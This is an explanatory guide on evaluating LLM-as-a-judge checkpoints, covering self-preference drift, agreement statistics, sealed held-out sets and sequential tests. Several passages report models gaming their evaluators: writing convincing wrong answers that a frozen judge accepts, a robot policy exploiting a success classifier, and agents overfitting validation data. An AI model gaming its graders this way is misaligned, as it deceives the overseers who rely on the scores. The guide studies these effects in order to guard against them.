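# How to tell whether a model's grading is improving or drifting toward its own taste

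## What a model judge does and why two kinds of change look alike

A model judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades the answers of language models. It reads a question, one or more answers and usually a list of criteria, then returns a score or names the better answer. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human graders are slow and costly, and older automatic measures work poorly on open-ended text. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), notes that BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, often correlate only weakly with human opinion on complex or creative tasks. The survey also lists known faults of model judges. Small changes to the prompt can change the verdict, and judges tend to favor long answers, answers in a particular position and the output of models similar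 to themselves.

These faults matter more when the judge keeps changing. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a judge's newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) is better than an older one. The newer checkpoint may have become better at telling good answers from bad ones, or it may have come to prefer answers that resemble its own. Several of the usual measures go up in both cases, and simple arithmetic shows why.

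### Scoring, choosing and training on the result

Judges come in two main forms. One scores a single answer. For example, *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) includes a prompt for a whole-number score from 0 to 100 that reflects helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, with no explanation. The other compares two answers to the same question and returns A, B or a tie. Some developers also have a judge rank a whole list of answers, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) treats as a third form.

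Whether to use single scores or comparisons depends on the purpose. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) needs single scores because it gives students' solutions partial credit against a rubric, where the absolute number matters. Comparisons suit collecting preferences, but they take longer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training a model against a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as against a scoring judge, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of answers.

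Developers use a model judge's verdicts to rank models, to pick the best of several candidate answers and to supply the reward in training. The training use can become a loop, as *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes. A model writes several answers to a prompt, then grades them itself under a judging prompt. Training makes the highly graded answers more likely and the others less likely, and the updated model writes and grades a new batch. Because the same parameters are used to write and grade, each round can change the judge as well as the writer, even if nobody intended to train the judging.

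Large developers now use versions of this loop. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a model that also serves as the judge during its own training, on tasks that no simple rule can check. Training optimises its writing and judging together. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that compares its own answers in pairs against written rubrics. Its developers keep updating the judge with results from tasks that have checkable answers, so its judgments are based partly on an outside standard. In *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026), one model writes and evaluates research reports, and the evaluator's extra reward depends on consistency between reports.

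Experiments with such loops have had mixed results. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested one on grade-school mathematics, with an answer format that suppressed reasoning and so kept accuracy low. The share of answers that the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. In a smaller audit, a frozen copy of the original judge passed 89% of the wrong answers written after training, up from 65% before, so the model had learned to write more convincing errors. In *J-Zero* (2026), by contrast, a judge that trained inside the loop improved on RM-Bench, a public test for judges. Its average rose from 92.61 to 93.95, and its accuracy on hard pairs, which test whether a judge is misled by surface polish, rose from 85.08 to 89.85.

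### Skill, taste, noise and leniency

A simple model helps to keep the possible changes apart. Suppose a judge compares answers A and B and picks A when the following sum is positive:

preference for A over B = (quality of A − quality of B) + w × (likeness of A − likeness of B) + noise

Quality is how well an answer meets the stated standard. Likeness is how closely the answer resembles what the judge itself would write, and the taste weight w sets how much likeness counts. Noise is variation in verdicts from causes that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the two answers. Skill is how closely verdicts follow the difference in quality between the answers. Because quality has a fixed weight of one, a judge's increased sensitivity to quality appears here as less noise and a smaller w.

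A judge improves when its noise or its taste weight falls. It drifts when its taste weight rises, because its verdicts then move toward its own taste without becoming more correct.

An invented example illustrates how these changes look from outside. One answer is better by one unit, the two answers differ by two units of likeness, and the noise follows a bell curve.

| Taste weight | Spread of noise | Correct when the better answer is more like the judge's writing | Correct when the worse answer is more like the judge's writing |
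|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 95% | 66% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | over 99% | 79% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 99% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | over 99% | 34% |

Doubling the taste weight lowers the judge's accuracy by 24 points on pairs where the worse answer resembles the judge's own writing, and raises it by a few points on the other pairs. If the test set has equal numbers of both, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and the drift is obvious. But if the answer that more closely resembles the judge's writing is the better one in nine pairs out of ten, overall accuracy rises from about 92% to 93%, and the drift looks like a small improvement.

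Less noise normally helps, but as the last row shows, it makes the judge wrong more often when taste outweighs quality on a pair. A reward for consistency reduces the noise, but nothing in it pushes the taste weight down.

Leniency is a judge's tendency to score everything high. It raises single scores by the same amount for every answer, but cancels out when the judge compares two answers. *CyclicJudge* (2026) models it as a fixed offset for each judge relative to the average of a panel, and notes that this method can't distinguish a bias shared by all the judges from quality, because the shared bias is part of the average.

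*Composition, Not Conversation* (2026) shows how to remove the effects of answer quality and judge leniency from a table of scores in which each of eleven models has graded all eleven. The method subtracts from each score the average that the graded model received and the average that the judge gave, then adds back the overall average. If a judge gives its own work 80 and gives 70 on average, while the panel gives that work 72 on average and the overall average is 65, the remainder is 80 − 72 − 70 + 65 = 3 points. This is the judge's apparent self-preference, or tendency to favour its own answers. In that study every model had a positive remainder for its own work, 2.6 points on average.

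A judge can be strict and still favour its own answers. The strictest of three judges in *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific requests, was markedly less strict with itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight current models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank and score all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale of 0 to 5, so the scores alone would have made it look modest.

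Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fit a regression close to the simple model above, in which a judge's score depends on a reference score from people, the judge's leniency, a bonus for its own answers, a few other terms and noise. In their illustration, the judge gives 0.8 points for each point of human score and adds 0.25 to its own answers, so if people score two answers at 0.5, it gives its own 0.65 and the other 0.40. Without the human scores, that bonus would be indistinguishable from a real difference in quality. The gap between the scores a judge gives its own answers and those it gives others understates the bonus when its answers are worse and overstates it when they are better. For example, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant average self-preference after allowing for quality, severity and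 differences among ten judges, though individual judges varied a good deal.

The taste term in the simple model depends on likeness rather than authorship, a choice supported by decent but incomplete evidence. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that model judges give higher marks than people do to text of low perplexity (text that the judge can easily predict), whoever wrote it. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed 21,828 choices between human and model descriptions of the same products, papers and films. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones, 77% to 95% of the time, and the extra preference for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

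Those models were older, and each choice was between a model's text and a person's. When Ansari and colleagues compared current models with each other, all eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found self-preference among the most predictable outputs, though the effect was clear on coding tasks and barely present on health questions. Familiarity probably explains only part of the effect, but as a first approximation, a judge's taste can be treated as a preference for text like its own.

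### The judge that always picks its own answer

In the extreme case, a judge's taste weight is so large that it always picks its own answer. Each pair in its test contains one of its own answers and one from a fixed rival. Each pair also has a reference label, the verdict the test treats as correct, which comes from people, a checkable answer or an uninvolved model.

Suppose a judge always picks the model's own answer. At the first checkpoint, that answer is better in 55% of pairs, so the judge is right 55% of the time. Training then improves the model's writing until its answer is better in 80% of pairs, which makes the judge right 80% of the time. Measured accuracy has risen by 25 points, although the judge still follows the same rule, which doesn't require reading the answers.

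In the work of Ansari and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers to the physicians' questions above 99.4% of competing answers. The panel as a whole also ranked Opus first by a wide margin, so most of those verdicts agreed with the other judges. In a second test, the eight models held consultations with a simulated patient, and the judges ranked the transcripts after two, four, six and eight turns. Opus ranked its own transcript above 51.6% of the others at two turns and 88.4% at eight.

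This is equivalent to climbing about 2.6 places in a list of eight. The other judges moved the same transcripts up by about 2.2 places, which suggests that most of the change came from better consultations and a small part from greater self-preference. This split depends on how reliable the panel is, since the other judges were also models and the physicians had not finished their own review.

The two kinds of change are easy to confuse because writing and judging tend to improve together. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on mathematics, factual questions and code, and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 between a model's accuracy at the tasks and its accuracy as a judge. They conclude that better writers are generally better judges, which is plausible. But every pair they used to measure judging includes the judge's own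 answer, so a model that always picked its own answer would also score higher as a judge if it were better at the tasks. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show how much of the relationship comes from skill at judging.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that always writes the better answer would be right to pick its own every time, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that those choices would count as bias in a careless test.

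### The basic statistics

Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs in which the judge's choice matches the reference label. If they match on 80 pairs out of 100, agreement is 80%. This is the "accuracy" in the example above. Choosing by coin flip would give about 50%.

The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. Many researchers, including Yuan and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, show the judge each pair twice with the order swapped and count a verdict that flips as a tie. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), 18 wins, 2 losses and 4 ties give a win rate of 83.3% if each tie counts as half a win and 90.0% if ties are left out.

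Dropping ties can also hide a real difference between judges. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the larger of two judges was mainly less noisy than the smaller one. It left 10.7% of pairs unresolved, compared with 33.5% for the smaller judge, but the two were similarly accurate on the pairs they resolved.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance by subtracting chance agreement from observed agreement, then dividing by one minus chance agreement. With 80% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means it is perfect. The correction can be large when most labels are the same. In the data of Spiliopoulou and colleagues, for example, all three human raters agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic for several raters, was only 0.28.

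Kappa also depends on how the verdicts are labeled. For the judge that always picks its own answer, labeling verdicts "first answer" or "second answer" in random order gives 50% chance agreement, and kappa rises from 0.10 at the first checkpoint to 0.60 at the second. With the labels "own answer" and "other answer", chance agreement at the second checkpoint is 80%, because the judge always says "own" and the reference label is "own" in 80% of pairs. Kappa is then zero at both checkpoints. The second labeling reveals this judge's bias, but a judge with a milder preference for its own answers would still score above zero, so a positive kappa does not rule out this bias.

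Rank correlation compares two orderings of the same answers. Suppose people rank four answers and the judge gives the same order except that it swaps the last two. The two orderings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Spearman's coefficient, which uses the differences in rank, is 0.80. Leniency doesn't affect either measure, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order.

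A confidence interval is the range of values that are plausible given the data. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Agreement of 80% on 100 pairs has an interval of about 72% to 88%, which narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5% on 1,000 pairs. For the 24 comparisons above, the interval is 70.8% to 93.8% if ties count as half and 69.9% to 97.2% if ties are excluded. Both intervals are too wide to show whether a gain of a few points between two checkpoints is real.

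### Better by what standard

All of these statistics take the reference label as given, and the simple model takes "quality" as given. This is harmless for a sum or a program that must pass its tests, but an essay, a summary or medical advice may have no single right verdict. Chen and colleagues chose checkable tasks because open-ended ones offer no objective way to separate quality from bias. Anyone who claims that one checkpoint judges better than another therefore has to say whose verdicts count and on which criteria.

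For example, Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking. Some of that gain may reflect the judge's skill if the standard calls for completeness, but the same verdicts reflect taste if it calls for brevity. In their data, the wording of the standard mattered less than one might expect, at least for clear cases. Rankings made with and without a written rubric agreed on 91.5% of pairs, but the full order of eight answers matched only 16.1% of the time because answers of similar quality changed places.

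People also have trouble with close cases. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, the smaller judge matched the human choice on 93.3% of the pairs it resolved where people had a strong preference, and on 55.0% of those where people were almost evenly split. A low score on the near-ties is weak evidence about the judge, because the people who supplied the labels barely agreed on them.

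## Setting up the comparison: what to freeze and what to keep out of training

Once a developer has decided whose verdicts count, a comparison of two judges should vary only the checkpoint. The old and new checkpoints should be given the same questions, answers and instructions, and scored against the same labels. If anything else changes between the two measurements, its effect can be mistaken for an improvement in the judge. Most of the work of setting up the comparison therefore comes before training starts.

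### Freezing everything except the judge

The first step is to save the old judge, including its weights, its sampling settings and the software that runs it. Old scores are not enough, because both judges must grade every new test item.

Hosted models are hard to freeze. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, asked twelve models to score 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. Partway through, a provider withdrew one of the models, leaving it without usable English scores. The audit also compared five pairs of older and newer models from the same provider, and the newer model was stricter or more lenient in every pair. In the pair that differed most, the newer model was 133 points stricter on a 1,000-point scale, so a class it graded would seem to write much worse than an equally good class graded by the older one. A developer who can't save the weights should at least have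 the old judge grade the whole test set, several times and in both orders, while it is still available.

The next thing to freeze is the prompt. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a rewording with the same meaning changed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases. That sample is small, but Li (2026) used a larger one in *Who Drifted*. When Li gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro a stricter judging prompt, its average scores for summaries fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on a scale of 0 to 1, depending on the criterion. Replacing the model with Gemini 3.5 Flash and keeping the old prompt changed the scores less, raising them by 0.03 to 0.07. If the new checkpoint was trained with a new prompt, the developer can run both judges with both prompts and compare the judges under each prompt.

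The scoring scale matters too. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had six models and twelve people score the same 150 items on several scales. Agreement between the models and the people, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale and 0.805 on the 0–10 scale. A developer who switched from 0–10 to 0–5 when the new checkpoint arrived could see agreement rise even if the judge had not changed.

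Easier material has the same effect. On the 0–5 scale, Li and colleagues found agreement of 0.905 on sentence similarity but 0.517 on open-ended chat answers, though each figure comes from only 25 items. The material can also change unintentionally if each checkpoint is tested on its own latest answers. This is how the judge that always picks its own answer went from 55% to 80% accuracy.

Both judges should therefore grade one fixed pool of answers. The pool should include answers from several unrelated models, to test the judges on unfamiliar writing, and from both checkpoints, because each judge may favour its own style. The new checkpoint's answers don't exist before training, but the developer can fix the questions, sampling settings and number of answers in advance, then freeze the answers before either judge grades them. The developer should report results separately for each model's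 answers, because the mix affects overall accuracy.

Cleaner labels also make a judge look better. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 85% of the time, and the labels are right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 78% of pairs. If the labels are right 98% of the time, the same judge agrees with them on about 84% of pairs. Human labels are often far from perfect. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's audit, two trained raters' scores correlated at only 0.62 to 0.77.

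Changing the source of the labels can do more harm if the new source is a model similar to the new judge, because agreement that comes from their shared taste then counts as skill. A developer who corrects the labels should rescore both judges against the corrected labels.

The last step before training is to write down the decision rule. It should state the main measure, the smallest gain worth having, the acceptable error rate, the maximum number of items, and how to count verdicts that change when the order of the answers changes. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a protocol for researchers who label text with language models, also calls for setting thresholds in advance and assigning a new version number whenever the test items change.

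Even a careful researcher benefits from a written rule. Sunkavalli's planned analysis suggested that a general impression of an essay affects models' separate sub-scores more than people's. A later check suggested the opposite, and Sunkavalli acknowledges that he or she might not have run it if the first result had been different.

For judges, the rule should require a gain in overall accuracy and no meaningful loss on pairs where the worse answer resembles the judge's own writing. The judge in the earlier example would have passed on overall accuracy alone, because its accuracy rose from 92% to 93% even though its taste weight doubled.

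### Anchor items

An anchor item is an answer with a fixed human label that the current judge grades again at intervals. Li uses anchors to resolve a common ambiguity. When a company monitors a product with a model judge and the scores fall, either the product has got worse or the judge has changed. The product can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels moves, the judge must have changed. (Li calls any such change "drift", whether or not it follows the judge's taste.)

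The method grades a random anchor at every fifth step. It attributes the change to the judge if the anchor scores trigger an alarm before the product scores do, or within a set window afterwards. With 200 anchors, it detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 simulated runs on chat answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, graded at every twentieth step, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each kind of text. The stricter prompt was a harder test because it also lowered the product scores. On chat answers, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs.

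Fewer anchors are enough to detect large changes. Sunkavalli estimates that grading the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, needed about 100 essays.

A developer who trains a judge already knows that it has changed, so anchors are more useful for checking the parts of the setup that should have stayed the same. For example, if a hosted model supplies the reference labels, anchors can reveal that its provider has updated it. This use extends Li's method, and Li did not test it.

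Anchors can't show that a judge's taste has stayed the same. Li's alarm tracks the average gap, so a judge that overrates some answers and underrates others by the same amount would not set it off. The human standard can also change, so Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

### Why evidence from inside the loop is not enough

A training loop produces its own evidence of improvement, such as rising scores and growing agreement with its training labels. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured how far such evidence can mislead. Their framework, SealedLoop, dates from November 2026 and tests robot and driving policies (models that turn camera images into actions), not graders of text.

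In the loops they study, a judge inside the loop helps to choose the training examples, and the new policy replaces the old one if it appears to perform better. SealedLoop adds a sealed judge, whose data, parameters and schedule stay hidden from the training process. The reported gain is the improvement according to the in-loop judge. The sealed gain is the improvement in the true task score on the sealed data. The difference between them has two parts:

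reported gain − sealed gain = judge error + transfer gap

judge error = reported gain − true gain on the loop's own data

transfer gap = true gain on the loop's own data − sealed gain

In the first round of one driving loop, the reported gain exceeded the sealed gain by 0.095 on a driving score from 0 to 1. Judge error accounted for 0.070 of that difference, which leaves about 0.025 for the transfer gap.

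The problem in the robot-arm experiments was judge error. A classifier used the final camera images to decide whether the arm had put an object in a basket, and in one round it accepted 65 of the policy's 196 failures. In the examples Huang and colleagues show, the gripper was still holding a can at the edge of the basket. A copy of the classifier from before the loop also accepted those examples, so the policy had found a weakness that was already there. The language model in Zhou's experiment likewise learned to write wrong answers that a frozen judge accepted.

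In driving, real improvements did not carry over to the sealed data, which came from Boston. The loops trained on data from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Policies that started from a published checkpoint gained 0.047 to 0.058 on the loop's own evaluation frames but lost 0.075 to 0.107 in Boston. About 70% of that drop appeared on unseen drives in the training cities, so the new city was only part of the cause. An in-loop judge that made no errors would still have kept 8 of the 15 new policies.

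No judge can detect the transfer gap from the loop's data alone. Suppose two situations have identical results inside the loop, but the new policy is better everywhere else in one and worse in the other. A rule that uses only the loop's results must give the same answer in both situations, so it will be wrong in one.

In-loop evidence can still be useful when gains carry over. In a driving loop designed to improve, a test that used true scores on the loop's own frames raised the score in Boston from 0.638 to 0.689. The sealed test left many small gains undecided and raised it only to 0.674, and the loop's learned judge raised it to 0.649. Sealing can therefore reduce progress, but a developer can't tell from inside the loop whether it is needed.

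Applying this split to judges of text is an inference. Here the model in training is a judge, and its true score is its agreement with sound reference labels. Judge error arises when the training loop measures progress against wrong labels, such as the judge's own verdicts. A transfer gap arises when judging improves on the training questions but not on other questions or on other models' answers. A judge that trains on its own verdicts about its own answers risks both, because its taste affects the labels and its style dominates the answers it trains on.

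An outside model can also be a poor source of labels. Huang and colleagues tried five outside models on the robot recordings. The largest accepted 3% of the failures that looked like successes, but recognised only 69% of true successes across all the recordings.

### A test that can stop early

SealedLoop decides whether to keep a new policy as follows:

1. Draw a test condition from the sealed data and run both policies on it.
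2. Subtract the old policy's score from the new one's. Because both policies face the same condition, the difference doesn't depend on whether the test happened to draw easy or hard conditions.
3. From the tenth pair on, calculate a 95% confidence interval for the average difference after every pair.
4. Accept the new policy if the whole interval is above zero, and reject it if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise draw another condition. If the result is still undecided when the budget runs out, roll back to the old policy.

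An ordinary confidence interval is valid for one look at the data. Checking it after every item and stopping at the first good result makes a false positive more likely. When Li repeated an ordinary significance test after every new anchor, it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on chat answers where nothing had changed. SealedLoop uses a wider interval that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true average at every look. On 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference was known, a test using this interval accepted 11 of 12 real gains, none of 59 losses and none of 5 near-ties, and it needed about half of the available data.

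*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) describes a simpler test for right-or-wrong outcomes and uses it to choose between prompts for small models. Neither study compares two judges of text, so the following version is an inference from both.

Both judges grade the same labelled pair in both orders, and a verdict that flips counts as wrong. If both judges are right or both are wrong, the developer skips the item. Otherwise the judge that was right wins. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of it on the new judge each time, so the stake is multiplied by 1.5 when the new judge wins and by 0.5 when it loses. The new judge passes when the stake reaches 20. If the new judge is no better than the old one, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks. Eight wins in a row from the start are enough to pass, as are 20 wins and 7 losses.

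A second stake, placed on the old judge, can show that the new one is worse. With two stakes, the threshold for each must be 40 to keep the total risk of a wrong decision at 5%.

The size of the bet determines which gains the test can find. With bets of half the stake, the stake tends to shrink unless the new judge wins more than 63% of the items that separate the two judges. If it wins 60%, bets of one fifth work better, and the stake takes about 150 such items to reach 20. If 15% of all items separate the judges, confirming this gain of three percentage points takes about 1,000 labelled items. The developer should therefore choose the bet in advance, based on the smallest gain worth having.

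Two details from SealedLoop carry over:

- **Related items are not independent evidence.** Huang and colleagues treat a whole drive as one unit. When they tested single frames instead, they got 10 false acceptances in 1,499 simulated comparisons with no real gain, compared with none for whole drives. For judges, the natural unit is the question, so the developer should average the results of all answer pairs for a question and use the interval version of the test.
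- **A test that stops early exaggerates the gain.** It tends to stop when the results so far are unusually good. The estimate of the gain should therefore come from all the items, including those that the test didn't need.

The rule about pairs where the worse answer resembles the judge's own writing needs a separate test that allows a small drop in accuracy, since requiring a gain would be stricter than necessary. For example, the developer could require the whole interval for the change in accuracy on those pairs to lie above −2 percentage points.

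### How a held-out set wears out

A held-out set consists of labelled items that played no part in training or in choosing between checkpoints. Each time a developer uses the set to choose a checkpoint, it becomes less held out. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each is tested on 500 items. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring one will score about 83% on average. Checkpoints from one training run make many of the same errors, which reduces this inflation but rarely removes it.

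*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this selection effect from two others. More rounds of testing make it more likely that a false gain will appear by chance. Later candidates may also be designed in response to earlier results, which gradually fits them to the test items. Standard corrections for multiple tests cover selection and repeated testing, but not this gradual fitting.

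Sun and colleagues had a language model make 200 rounds of changes to a program that classifies types of forest. When the process kept whichever change scored best on a reused set of 2,000 examples, about 19% of the accepted changes brought no improvement on separate data. Under another common rule, the rate was 20.7%. They reduced it to zero by returning only the decision to accept or reject, not the scores, and by requiring stronger evidence as the rounds went on.

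Requiring the extra evidence makes the test moderately less sensitive. With an overall error rate of 5% and one candidate per round, their formula allows a 1.25% chance of error in the first comparison, but only about one in a million in the tenth, after two acceptances. If the two judges differ on 15% of 2,000 items, the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect rises from about 2.8 to 4.7 percentage points. ZayxShawn's test lacks this protection because its 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so twenty useless checkpoints would be expected to produce up to one false acceptance.

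How much this matters in practice is less clear. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) gave AI research agents eight machine-learning tasks, including training a model to predict which answers people prefer. The agents did as well or better when they learned only whether each attempt had beaten the previous best, and their gains generally held up on new data. They overfitted seriously when they could read the validation data and were told to maximise the score at all costs. In that setup, their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on new data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

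The forest experiment is more consistent with this than its false acceptances suggest. The loose and strict rules ended with almost the same true improvement, 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points, because most false acceptances did little harm. But someone deciding whether one particular checkpoint is better needs that decision to be right, so the stricter rule is worth using despite its drawbacks.

A practical arrangement uses three sets of items. The developer can use a development set freely to choose among checkpoints, then submit one finished candidate to a sealed set and receive only a yes or no. A third set stays untouched until there is reason to doubt the sealed set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes a similar restriction, in which analysts can consult a held-out set only through an algorithm that limits what they learn.

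Scores on the sealed set must also determine which policy is kept. In SealedLoop's comparison runs, the researchers recorded sealed scores in every round, but some of the loops in which the in-loop judge made the final decision still kept a worse policy.

According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), secure testing programmes publish their specifications and evidence of validity but keep live questions and answer keys secret. A developer can likewise publish the criteria, the mix of answers and the decision rule, but should keep the items, the labels and the list of mistakes on individual items from anyone who chooses training data. New items are safer than public ones, which may already be in the model's training data.

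## Measuring agreement with people on held-out answers

Once the set of test items is fixed, the developer needs people to label them. If the newer checkpoint agrees with those people more often than the older one on answers that neither checkpoint wrote, the gain can't come from a checkpoint favoring its own answers. Agreement with people is therefore the natural first measure. The strength of this evidence depends on who labels the items, how much the labelers agree with each other, and how many items they label.

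### Collecting the labels

Human labels are often weaker evidence than they look. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent computational linguistics papers that used people to evaluate long model-written texts. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were three raters and 170 items. Only 46% of the papers reported how well their raters agreed, and none calculated in advance how many items they needed. Reporting was not obviously better in papers that used human labels to check model judges.

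The raters need to be able to apply the stated standard. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) recommend experts where possible and at least highly trained crowd workers otherwise. The people who trained the judge are convenient but poor raters, because they have a stake in the result and may recognise the model's style. A practice round on items outside the test set shows whether the raters understand the criteria, though it won't remove all disagreement. After three weeks of training, the coders used by Mei and colleagues still matched the lead authors on only 81% of yes-or-no questions about what a paper reported, with a kappa of 0.51.

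Raters should not know who wrote an answer or how either judge graded it, so the developer should remove model names and stock phrases that reveal the author. A person who has read a pair once can't judge it afresh in the other order, so the developer should also randomise the order across raters. The model judges don't have this problem and can grade every pair in both orders.

The main agreement figure should come only from pairs in which people or unrelated models wrote both answers. Pairs that include an answer by either checkpoint belong in a separate table. A smaller or older model from the same family counts as related, since a judge's taste seems to depend more on how closely an answer resembles its own than on whether it wrote the answer.

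### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is how often people agree with each other on the same items, and it varies widely by task. In the datasets that Calderon and colleagues collected, two raters agreed 86% of the time on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, 66% of the time on which of two chatbot conversations was better, and 33% of the time on the relation between two words, which had 16 possible categories. A judge that agrees with people 70% of the time would be doing poorly on the restaurant reviews but very well on the word relations.

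"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each rater picks the better of two answers 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. The expected agreement is then:

| Compared with | A judge as good as one rater | A perfect judge |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 68% | 80% |
| The majority of three raters | 74% | 90% |

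The fair comparison is between the judge's average agreement with individual raters and the raters' average agreement with each other, on the same items. A common mistake is to compare both the judge and each rater with the majority vote, which favors the raters because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. In this example, each rater agrees with the majority 84% of the time, while an equally good judge agrees with it only 74% of the time.

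Noisy labels also shrink the measured difference between two judges. A real gain of three points in accuracy appears as a gain of 1.8 points in agreement with one such rater per item, and 2.4 points with the majority of three. For the same precision, using one rater per item requires about 1.7 times as many items but only 58% as many labels in total. However, single labels aren't enough to determine the ceiling. A developer with a tight budget could therefore have three people label a random subset of a few hundred items and one person label the rest.

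### Testing a judge against a panel of people

The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues introduced, puts the judge and the raters on an equal footing. It needs at least three raters and works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater.
2. On each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining raters, and how well the left-out rater matches them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
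4. Use a paired significance test to check that the judge's share is higher than the rater's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. Repeat for every rater, and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

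Suppose three raters choose A, A and B, and the judge chooses A. If we leave out the third rater, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the judge wins the item. If we leave out the first rater instead, the remaining verdicts are A and B. The judge and the first rater each match one of them, so they tie.

A model can have higher raw agreement than the experts and still fail the test. On the chatbot conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time, compared with 66% agreement between experts, yet it beat none of the three experts. The small sample may be part of the reason, since each expert had labelled only about 82 items. When Calderon and colleagues tried several prompting methods, at least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets.

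The test requires the same raters to label all the items, which many projects can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws three human labels for each, and replaces one with the judge's verdict. It then uses Krippendorff's alpha to compare agreement within the mixed panel to agreement within the human panel. The judge passes if the swap almost never increases disagreement by more than 10%. For example, if the human panel has an alpha of 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by up to 0.04.

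Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets. The judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. On one image dataset with known correct labels, the test passed eight of the nine set-ups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate. The result means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is 0.2 or above. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs were below 0.2.

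Both tests check whether a judge can stand in for a person, and about 100 items are often enough for this. They may not show which of two checkpoints is better, because both may pass or both may fail. The continuous score that each method also produces is better suited to this comparison. In one method, it is the average share of items on which the judge does at least as well as a left-out rater, and in the other, it is the average agreement of the mixed panel. A developer can calculate either score for both checkpoints on the same resampled items and put an interval around the difference, though this usually takes far more than 100 items.

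### When more than one verdict is reasonable

Raters sometimes disagree because they are careless, and sometimes because an item has two defensible answers. Raters are usually told to pick one answer, so their labels don't show which reason applies. For example, when a short reply and a long reply are equally good, people who would accept either may habitually pick the short one, while the judge picks the long one. The judge's choice then counts as an error, although nobody thinks it was wrong.

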